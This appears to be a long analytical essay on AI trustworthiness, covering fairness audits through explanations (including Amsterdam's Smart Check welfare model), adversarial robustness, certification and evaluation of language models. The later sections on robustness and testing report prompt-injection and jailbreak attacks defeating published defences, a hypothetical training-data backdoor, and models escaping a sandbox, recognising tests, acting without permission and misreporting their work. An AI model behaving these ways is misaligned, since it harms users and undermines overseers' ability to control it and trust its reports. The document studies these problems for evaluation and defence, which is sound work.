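Suppose the bank's black box approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a gap of 18 points. The simpler model that explains it approves 58% and 52%, so its average errors are −2 and +10 points. Someone who studied the explanation would see a gap of only 6 points and might stop worrying. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so an explanation can be wrong about many individuals in a group and still show the correct gap. It shows the wrong gap when its average error differs between groups.

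In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison with six methods and three datasets. They found disparities more often with neural networks than with linear models, and more often with SHAP and Integrated Gradients than with some other methods. To show why this could matter, they imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on details such as the hospital's name. If its explanations reveal this for men but list plausible symptoms for women, doctors will overrule the model's bad advice for men but follow it for women. The explanations would then cause unequal treatment, even though the model was equally bad for everyone.

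That example is hypothetical, and Balagopalan and colleagues also relied on a simulation to estimate the effect on decisions. The real effect may be small, since explanations only weakly affect people's accuracy in experiments. But the gaps in fidelity are a good reason to report an explanation method's fidelity by group.

### Equal outcomes for different reasons

Comparing outcomes can also miss unfair treatment. A lending model could penalise debt more heavily in group B than in group A, but offset this by rewarding steady employment more in group B. Approval rates might then be equal for the two groups, but an applicant from group B with large debts and a new job would have good reason to complain of being treated worse than a similar applicant from group A.

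Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses explanations to test whether features contribute differently to two groups' scores. He calculates Shapley values for many people, then trains a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from those values alone. If the inspector predicts better than chance, the features are contributing differently, even if the groups' approval rates are equal.

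This is probably the best case for using explanations to detect unfairness, though it requires many explanations and data on everyone's group. The result also needs interpreting. Suppose a formula gives everyone the same number of points per euro of income, but group A earns more. The inspector could then guess people's groups from their income points. Whether this counts as unequal treatment depends on whether a lender may legitimately consider income, which the inspector can't decide.

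Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review more than 300 publications from 2016 to 2025 on fairness and explanation. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model uses the same process for different groups. That would require knowing how the model would have treated an applicant if she had belonged to another group. The answer depends on what else about her would have been different, such as her address or her school, and you can't work that out from records of real applicants without assumptions about what causes what. They also warn against confusing fair explanations with a fair model, since everyone could get equally good explanations of a model that discriminates.

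Their conclusion is only about whether explanations can certify that a system is fair. Explanations could still provide evidence of a problem, as Ferrara's inspector might, just as an abnormal blood test is informative even though a normal one doesn't prove that you are healthy.

Ferrara also points out that audits of any kind are unreliable for small groups. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants regardless of group, and an auditor samples 20 people from each of two groups. In about 23% of such audits, a given group's approval rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance. With 500 people from each group, this would almost never happen. Auditors soon run into this problem when they look at combinations of traits, such as older migrant women, so Ferrara wants them to report when they have too little data to reach a conclusion.

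### When the party being judged provides the explanation

A bank that rejects an applicant usually chooses which explanation she gets. The bank wants to avoid being sued, and she wants to know whether she has grounds to sue. Bordt et al. (2022) drew attention to settings like this, in which the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests.

A bank can take advantage of its position without lying. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who is refused a loan. Bob, the lender, truthfully tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man, but Bob doesn't tell her this, although he had said that he preferred explanations that change as few features as possible.

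Alice received the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice thought might be enough for CK, but nothing in it suggested that she had a discrimination claim.

Detecting such selection is very difficult. Hinns and colleagues considered auditors who see only the explanations and auditors with partial or full access to the procedure that generated them. Even auditors with full access often could not distinguish selected explanations from honest ones, because honest explanations of the same decision vary so much. An auditor who reproduces an explanation confirms that the procedure can generate it, but cannot rule out that the provider had a better one.

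Researchers have also shown that a model can rely on a protected attribute while its explanations appear not to. Detection seems more promising here. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) scored explanations by how well their top-ranked features predict the model's output, and this test exposed the misleading explanations produced by a leading deception method. An explanation that named a close proxy instead might still pass. Auditors can also compare fidelity across groups, since a large gap may be a sign of concealment, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that such gaps also arise when nobody is hiding anything.

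Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should constrain how providers generate explanations instead of hoping to catch them afterwards. A provider could have to fix its method, its settings and its rule for ranking explanations before it generates any. For fairness, auditors would need more than explanations:

- the ability to run the model themselves, including on pairs of applications that are identical except for the protected attribute;
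- the results for each group, including what later happened to the people concerned;
- a statement of what the developers trained the model to predict, and on which data.

An auditor using the first of these could have discovered Alice's grounds for complaint by running the model twice. Obermeyer and colleagues used the second and third.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave outsiders much of this access to Smart Check, a model it had designed to be both explainable and fair. The city began work on the model in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

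Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story behind them.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a largely readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and whether she had received benefits before. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. In *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, officials promised that the model would make "transparent and explainable" which data had led to each flag.

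The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been harder on some groups, the model could learn to be harder on them too. The data were also unrepresentative, since more than half of the cases were labelled as deserving investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated several for the first version of the model:

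| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those not needing investigation that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, since an investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits.

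The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones. The city also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

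The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more, and they did the reverse among those who had not deserved it. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as expected from Chouldechova's formula. So did a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

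In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging people was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and be easy to fix. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. A gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

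The project's manager wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but admitted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

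Smart Check is only one system, and a better-trained model might have done well. But it counts against the idea that readability is enough to show that a system is fair. The corrected model passed its test on old applications and then failed on new ones. An explanation of its curves would have been the same both times, because the applicants had changed and the model had not. The city discovered the first bias, the apparent success of the correction and the reversal by counting wrongful flags in each group.

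The investigation also shows how outsiders can audit a system when privacy law forbids them to see individual records. The journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them on its data and returned totals for eight demographic groupings. The journalists had to trust the city to report the results honestly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures. They still learned much more this way than they could have from any number of explanations of individual decisions.

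### What people can do with reasons

Defenders of explanation can reply that fairness involves more than statistics. A welfare applicant who learns that the city has recorded her assets incorrectly can get the record corrected, and a table of error rates would not help her do that. People can also object to a criterion itself, whatever results it produces.

Amsterdam presented its plans to screen welfare applications by algorithm to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. According to Pulitzer Center, the council's criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. The council still opposed the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent and that screening everyone by algorithm was therefore disproportionate. This was an objection to the system's purpose, and members could make it before anyone had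 measured any bias. They needed to know what the system was for and which variables it would use, but the city could have told them that even if the system had been a black box.

Explanations can also help ordinary people notice unfairness, although what they notice depends on the format. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) compared four styles of explanation in an experiment with more than 160 people. Some styles were better at exposing problems with the whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in a particular case. People also considered some styles inherently less fair than others. An organisation could therefore make its model seem fairer just by changing the style of its explanations.

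In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that you can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. If she is right, even good explanations and tests before launch will miss some unfairness. The people affected will have to discover it, and they will need ways to complain. Amsterdam's first test suggests, though, that a city can catch some unfairness earlier by trying a model on real applications without acting on the results.

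To test how much explanations help auditors, researchers could build models with known faults. One model might use race directly, another might use a proxy for race, a third might predict the wrong target, as the health algorithm did, and a fourth might be fair to past applicants but not to new ones. Some auditors would get explanations, some would get outcomes by group, and some would get both. Explanations would probably help most with the first two faults. If they also helped auditors find the other two, that would be strong evidence against the view that fairness needs separate tests.

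The claim about individuals needs different evidence. A welfare office could explain its decisions to a random half of the people it investigates and count how many in each half get a mistake corrected. It should report the counts separately for groups such as people who don't speak the language well or can't afford a lawyer, because they may benefit much less from the same explanation.

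## Can testing show that a system is robust and secure?

Amsterdam found the bias in its welfare model by counting mistakes on real applications, which nobody had written to make the model fail. An attacker would write inputs for that purpose, so people who base trust on tested reliability need tests that remain informative when an opponent chooses the inputs. People who want separate criteria doubt that a good record on ordinary cases is evidence about such inputs.

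### What a clean record proves

If a bank runs its loan model on 3,000 random applications and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The same calculation gave a limit of about 0.6% for the first 500 patients in Utah's acne pilot.

The limit holds only if later applications come from the same pool as the 3,000. Cresswell notes the same condition for conformal prediction, a method that gives a list of possible answers and guarantees that the list includes the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The guarantee lapses if new cases differ systematically from those the developers used to calibrate the method.

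A system's inputs can change without an attack, and tests can miss the failures that result. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) mentions a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Test drives on nights when clouds hid the moon would have missed this problem, however many miles they covered.

A test can correctly show that a system rarely fails on ordinary cases and still miss a weakness that an attacker has planted. Suppose a dishonest broker has poisoned a bank's training data so that the model approves anyone who names one invented employer. A test on 3,000 past applications, or even three million, would find nothing wrong, because no past applicant named that employer. The failure rate on applications like those would be below 0.1%, as the test indicated, but the model would approve every client the broker told to name the employer.

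The bank also cannot test every possible input. A form with ten entries and 100 possible values for each has 10²⁰ versions, and checking a million a second would take about three million years. Shen argued that people who can run a model on any input can judge whether to trust it, but to judge its security they would also need to know which inputs to try. A long history of success, one of Durán's reliability indicators, has the same weakness because it covers only the inputs the system has already received.

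Some researchers search for the worst input as hard as a real attacker would, while others try to prove that no input within a defined set can cause a failure.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. A defence can pass by recognising those particular attacks, even if it can't stop new ones. In an adaptive evaluation, testers study the defence, or at least observe when it fails, and change their attacks accordingly.

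Early tests of image classifiers often overstated how robust they were. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many defences looked robust until researchers adapted attacks to them in 2018. By 2020, designers had started running adaptive tests themselves, but outsiders still broke thirteen of those defences. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a re-test of more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. For most of the models, the original figure for accuracy under attack was more than ten percentage points too high.

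A defence tested only with weak attacks can look stronger than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attack tools can invalidate robustness claims based on them, and ranks attack programs by how well they expose a model's weaknesses. A model's accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack could reduce accuracy further.

Mądry and colleagues' method, which trains a model to resist the worst allowed change to each example, has held up better than other defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that only this kind of training has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of change the training searches over.

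Even so, the protection is partial. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 image classifiers trained in this way. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, gets 93.6% of ordinary pictures right, but only 75.28% when an attacker may change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 categories, 30 models average 73.12% on ordinary pictures and 46.69% under attack, even though the attacker may change each value by only 4 steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) reported similar figures for further ImageNet models. One fell from 75.3% to 38.8%, and another from 75.0% to 53.6%.

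These models also have trouble with a different kind of attack. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Each model's worst result was below random guessing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem and say it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

### Language models and hidden instructions

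The two main kinds of attack on language models are indirect prompt injections, like the sentence hidden in an employer's letter, and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to produce something its developers want it to refuse.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against these attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, which trains a model to ignore hidden instructions, the success rate rose from the 2% originally reported to 96%. Attackers broke through another defence 76% of the time when they knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked.

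They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selection of the tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. With image classifiers, simple programs had found better attacks than people could. A developer who tests a language model only with automated attacks is therefore probably underestimating the danger.

Ma and colleagues repeated the exercise with less powerful attackers, who could see only whether an attempt had worked. They tested ten defences for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and payments. One filter for hidden instructions, PIGuard, stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but it let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues had got past the same filter 71% of the time. Their attackers could also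 see how likely the filter rated each attempt to be an attack, and the two tests differed in other ways, so a success rate for PIGuard means little without a description of the attacker.

On the same agent, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. Adapted attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take. A defence like this doesn't have to recognise a hidden instruction. If the agent that summarises loan documents can't change an applicant's score, a forged letter can't make it do so, though the letter could still distort the summary.

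Restrictions work only if someone can say in advance what the agent should do. A request such as "do whatever the email asks" gives an attacker much more room than "pay €200 to this account", and attacks succeeded much more often on such open-ended requests. Ma and colleagues point out that people often leave the details to the agent.

The models themselves have improved. The security firm Gray Swan runs a prompt-injection benchmark that measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an Anthropic model from November 2025, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results for its successor from July 2026. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds the newer model's rate for a single attempt.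 The last column of the table below shows what the rate would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Attempts | Attacker succeeds | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

A patient attacker got through most of the time, even though a rate of 4.7% sounds fairly safe. The shortfall from 99% to 63% suggests that the model was much weaker in some situations than in others, which an average does not show.

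The fall to 2.0% looks like real progress, although the two versions of the benchmark may not be comparable. Other developers' models did worse, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% after 15 attempts. The 2026 test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. If testers collected those attacks in advance and didn't rewrite them for each model, the test was closer to fixed than adaptive.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browsing agent. Attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone. With two safeguards, which scan incoming text and block dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

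An agent can also score zero by refusing to do anything, so a test has to count how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes. *APEX* (2026), which does count them, presents a defence that cut successful attacks to 0% on two benchmarks and kept the agent useful. A rival defence became less useful under attack because it rejected more legitimate work. But APEX's designers chose the attacks. They also tried AutoDojo in one setting, found that it barely improved on the original attacks, and left that setting out of their reported stress tests. They concede that a broader evaluation needs stronger attacks. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also started out with attack success rates near zero, so it would be sensible to wait until outsiders have attacked this one before trusting it.

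*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicted that outsiders would rarely do this for language models because attacks on them cost so much. That now looks too pessimistic, because Nasr and colleagues did it within the year and AutoDojo needs only a small budget. A remaining problem, which Rando and colleagues point out, is that companies often update their models without saying so, and a test result doesn't automatically carry over to the next version.

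### Certificates

The other response is to prove that no change within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. Tocchetti and colleagues call this certified robustness. A standard method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues set out in 2019. It replaces the model's answer with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
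2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give the label that wins most often.

If the most common label has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up has *p*₂, nobody can change the winner by altering the original picture by less than

*R* = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) )

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius *R* is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

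The formula works because noise makes two nearby pictures harder to tell apart. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance *d*, the noisy copies of the old and new pictures still largely overlap. For any classifier, the move can lower Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) by at most *d*/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) by at most the same amount. In the example, a move of 0.64 shifts each by at most 1.28, so in the worst case both reach 0 and the two labels tie at 50%. After any smaller move, the original top label is still the most likely.

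Nobody knows *p*₁ exactly, so the defender estimates it from a random sample of noisy copies. Random testing failed against the dishonest broker, but it is valid here because the defender draws the noise and the attacker can't influence it. Even if every copy gets the same label, the sample can only establish a limited radius. With 3,000 copies, for example, the defender can be 95% confident that *p*₁ is at least 0.999, which gives a radius of about 1.5.

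A radius of 0.64 is small. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the certificate covers changing all of them at once by about 3 steps out of 255 each, while the attacker in Bunzel's figures may change each by 8 steps. For a typical ImageNet picture, with about 150,000 values, the certificate covers less than half a step per value.

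The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. A classifier that calls every picture a cat has an unlimited radius. And many threats lie outside it altogether:

- Turning a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixels by a lot, although a person would see the same object.
- Under distribution shift, the new pictures may be nowhere near the ones that the defender certified.
- If someone has poisoned the training data, the certificate may protect the answer that the attacker wanted.
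- A thief who copies the model's weights doesn't need to alter any input.

A small change to a photograph leaves its subject the same, so it makes sense to require a system to give it the same label. No similar requirement works for instructions hidden in text, because text has no comparable measure of distance, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a letter. Rando and colleagues add that a harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input was, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences as long as nobody can formally define or limit the attack.

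Robustness certificates are strongest where the threat is easiest to describe. If income is the only entry an applicant can falsify, a bank could use a certificate to show that misstating it by less than a set amount wouldn't change a given decision, but the bank couldn't get a certificate for the language model that reads the applicant's letters.

### Models that recognise tests

Some recent language models can tell a test from other input, so the assumption made so far, that a model treats them alike, may not hold. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when researchers were testing it, and told them that it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening". OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026), reported more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

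Test results can be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 random tests but recognises 90% of them as tests. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the other 300 are evidence about real use, and the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit on its failure rate in real use. Researchers can't easily correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

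Anthropic's results from November 2026 are hard to interpret for this reason. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and set them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model outside its own release, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model may have become much better behaved, better at spotting this sort of test, or both.

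OpenAI tested whether models given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, said in a statement quoted by Transformer that because the model recognised tests so often, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

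Tests can, however, show that a system falls short. OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. According to a Reuters report on CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it follows people's intentions. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model had improved in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation.

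OpenAI could make this decision without knowing how often the model recognised tests, because test recognition mostly makes a model look better than it is. If a model misbehaves anyway, there is good reason to hold it back. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about attacks, arguing that the most an evaluation can do for a defence is to try hard to break it and fail. The GPT-6.1 case shows that tests can justify distrusting a model, and that a company will sometimes act on that distrust at a commercial cost, but it doesn't show that the models which pass are safe.

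### Looking inside

If a model can behave well just for its testers, the obvious next step is to examine its internal workings, as Amodei wants to do. It should be much harder for a model to disguise those workings than to give testers the answers they want.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to find this argument convincing. In a post written in a personal capacity, Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he says that it holds inspection to a lower standard than testing. People notice that tests can miss deception, then assume that inspection has no equally serious flaw. Nanda thinks it has several:

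- The methods introduce errors. A network can store many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity, and current tools separate them imperfectly.
- Researchers have no answer key, so they can't easily check whether they have interpreted a pattern correctly.
- Finding evidence of deception is much easier than proving that there is none. A researcher who finds nothing may have missed it, and it isn't clear whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.

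One commenter on the post suggested a way around the last problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deception hidden there. Another replied that existing explanations capture perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. The proposal seems sound in principle, but in 2025 nobody was close to understanding a model that well.

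Nanda concludes that neither testing nor inspection is likely to be highly reliable (something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) for systems much more intelligent than people. He allows that this might change if AI systems do the research. For now, he wants several imperfect methods used together, including inspection.

The value of combining methods depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose tests miss 20% of dangerous models and inspection misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6% of dangerous models get past both. If inspection misses every model that the tests miss, 20% still get through and inspection adds nothing. Inspection has a good chance of catching some models that the tests miss, because a model that behaves well in a test may still show signs of having recognised the test. That seems to me the best reason to include inspection, even if it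 isn't reliable on its own.

The laboratories have reported some findings of this kind. In the 2025 exercise that Amodei described, several teams found a flaw that another team had planted in a model. According to gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model internally represents when it is being evaluated without mentioning it, so someone who read only the model's text would have missed this. Anthropic also lists interpretability research among its evidence on Mythos 5.2, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

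The Opus 4.6 finding is useful, but it makes the model's good test results less reassuring. Inspection found something real in both cases, but neither case shows that inspection could establish that a model has no hidden faults, which is what a developer most wants to know before a release.

Simpler tools may be enough for some purposes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", the small programs that Boppana and colleagues used to read a model's answer from its internal activity. A probe can detect only what a researcher has thought to look for, and tests have the same weakness.

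### Better evidence

The most informative evidence about attacks would come from outsiders who know how a defence works and are paid for breaking it. They should report how much time and money each success took, because a 2% success rate after 15 attempts is very different from 2% after a month's work by experts. Testing should continue once the defence is in use and start again when the model changes. If several defences survived a few years of this, the case for tested reliability would be much stronger, even without a proof.

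To check whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test, researchers could find the internal pattern that represents being in a test, turn it down, and run the same tests again. If misbehaviour rose, the original score was probably too good. They would also have to turn down unrelated patterns by the same amount as a comparison, since any interference might make a model behave worse. Developers could then check the result by comparing test scores with how often the model misbehaves on similar tasks for customers.

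Researchers could measure what inspection adds to testing by training some models to misbehave only outside tests and leaving others unmodified. One group of teams could only run the models, while a second group could also examine their internals. If the second group caught more of the faulty models without raising more false alarms, that would justify using inspection alongside testing.

Developers should also decide beforehand which results would stop a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each new model and then makes a judgement, without making clear what score on its biological tests would have triggered stricter precautions. He thinks most of these decisions have been good, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in what a model can do.

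## Do explainability, robustness, security and fairness conflict?

Cresswell describes a fictional bank, SiloBank, in which separate teams check a new credit-card model. One team approves its robustness and explanations, and another finds it fair. The privacy team then asks for better protection of customers' data, so the developers retrain the model with a method that adds random noise, but nobody repeats the fairness test. Months later, a married couple who share their finances apply for the same card, and the bank approves only one of them. An internal audit finds that the retrained model heavily disadvantages women.

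If improving one property can damage another, a good fairness result is evidence only about the version of the model that the bank tested. How much this matters depends on where the conflict comes from. Some conflicts, such as the one Chouldechova proved between fairness criteria, are mathematical, and no method can avoid them where the proof's assumptions hold. Researchers have measured others on particular models and data. Many of these come from one technique, such as adding noise, and a better technique might remove them.

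### A proof for accuracy and robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In a lending version of this task, a bank has one strong piece of evidence about each applicant, a verified repayment record that correctly predicts 95% of the time whether the applicant will repay. It also has 10,000 weak signals, such as the hour at which the applicant filled in the form. Each signal has a standard deviation of 1 across people, with a mean of 0.03 for those who will repay and −0.03 for those who will default.

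A single weak signal is right about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 signals has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. A lender that cares only about accuracy would use the average and ignore the repayment record.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every weak signal by 0.06. He can make a future defaulter's signals look exactly like those of someone who will repay, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier has this problem. If the strong feature is right with probability *p*, and a classifier gets a share 1 − δ of ordinary cases right, then

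accuracy under attack ≤ δ · *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

In ordinary data, the repayment record and the weak signals point to opposite predictions for about 5% of applicants, and the weak signals are nearly always right about them. A classifier that makes mistakes on only 1% of all applicants can follow the repayment record in at most a fifth of these cases. After the attack, the record and the weak signals point to opposite predictions for 95% of applicants, but now the record is right. The classifier can't distinguish an attacked applicant from an ordinary one with the same data, so it still follows the record in at most a fifth of these cases, or 19% of all applicants.

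The 19% figure overstates the conflict. A lender that used only the repayment record would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Full robustness would therefore lower its accuracy by about five points, and more training data would not reduce that loss.

The proof requires the strong feature to be imperfect, the weak signals to overlap between the two kinds of applicant, and the attacker to be able to move each signal by at least the distance between the two means.

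### Do real data fit the proof?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked the assumption about overlap on four sets of pictures by measuring how far each picture is from the nearest one with a different label. In CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, any two pictures from different categories differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually let an attacker change each value by up to 0.031. The other three sets gave similar results, apart from a handful of duplicate or noisy pictures.

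If any two classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class is always right, even when the picture is changed by less than *r*. Because such a classifier exists for these pictures, Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic".

But that classifier needs a list of every picture that could belong to each class, and nobody has such a list. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that training may not find a robust and accurate classifier even if one exists and ordinary accuracy is easy to learn.

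*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in the proof may not be producing adversarial examples. Such an example is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, but an attacker who shifts all the weak signals may make the other answer more likely to be right. The paper acknowledges that this objection depends on how adversarial examples are defined.

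Both replies seem stronger for photographs than for lending. Of two applicants with identical forms, one may repay and the other default, so no distance separates the two groups. An applicant who fakes her signals hasn't changed her ability to repay, so the right answer stays the same. Lenders, insurers and fraud investigators should therefore take the theorem more seriously than designers of image classifiers need to.

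### The measured cost of robustness

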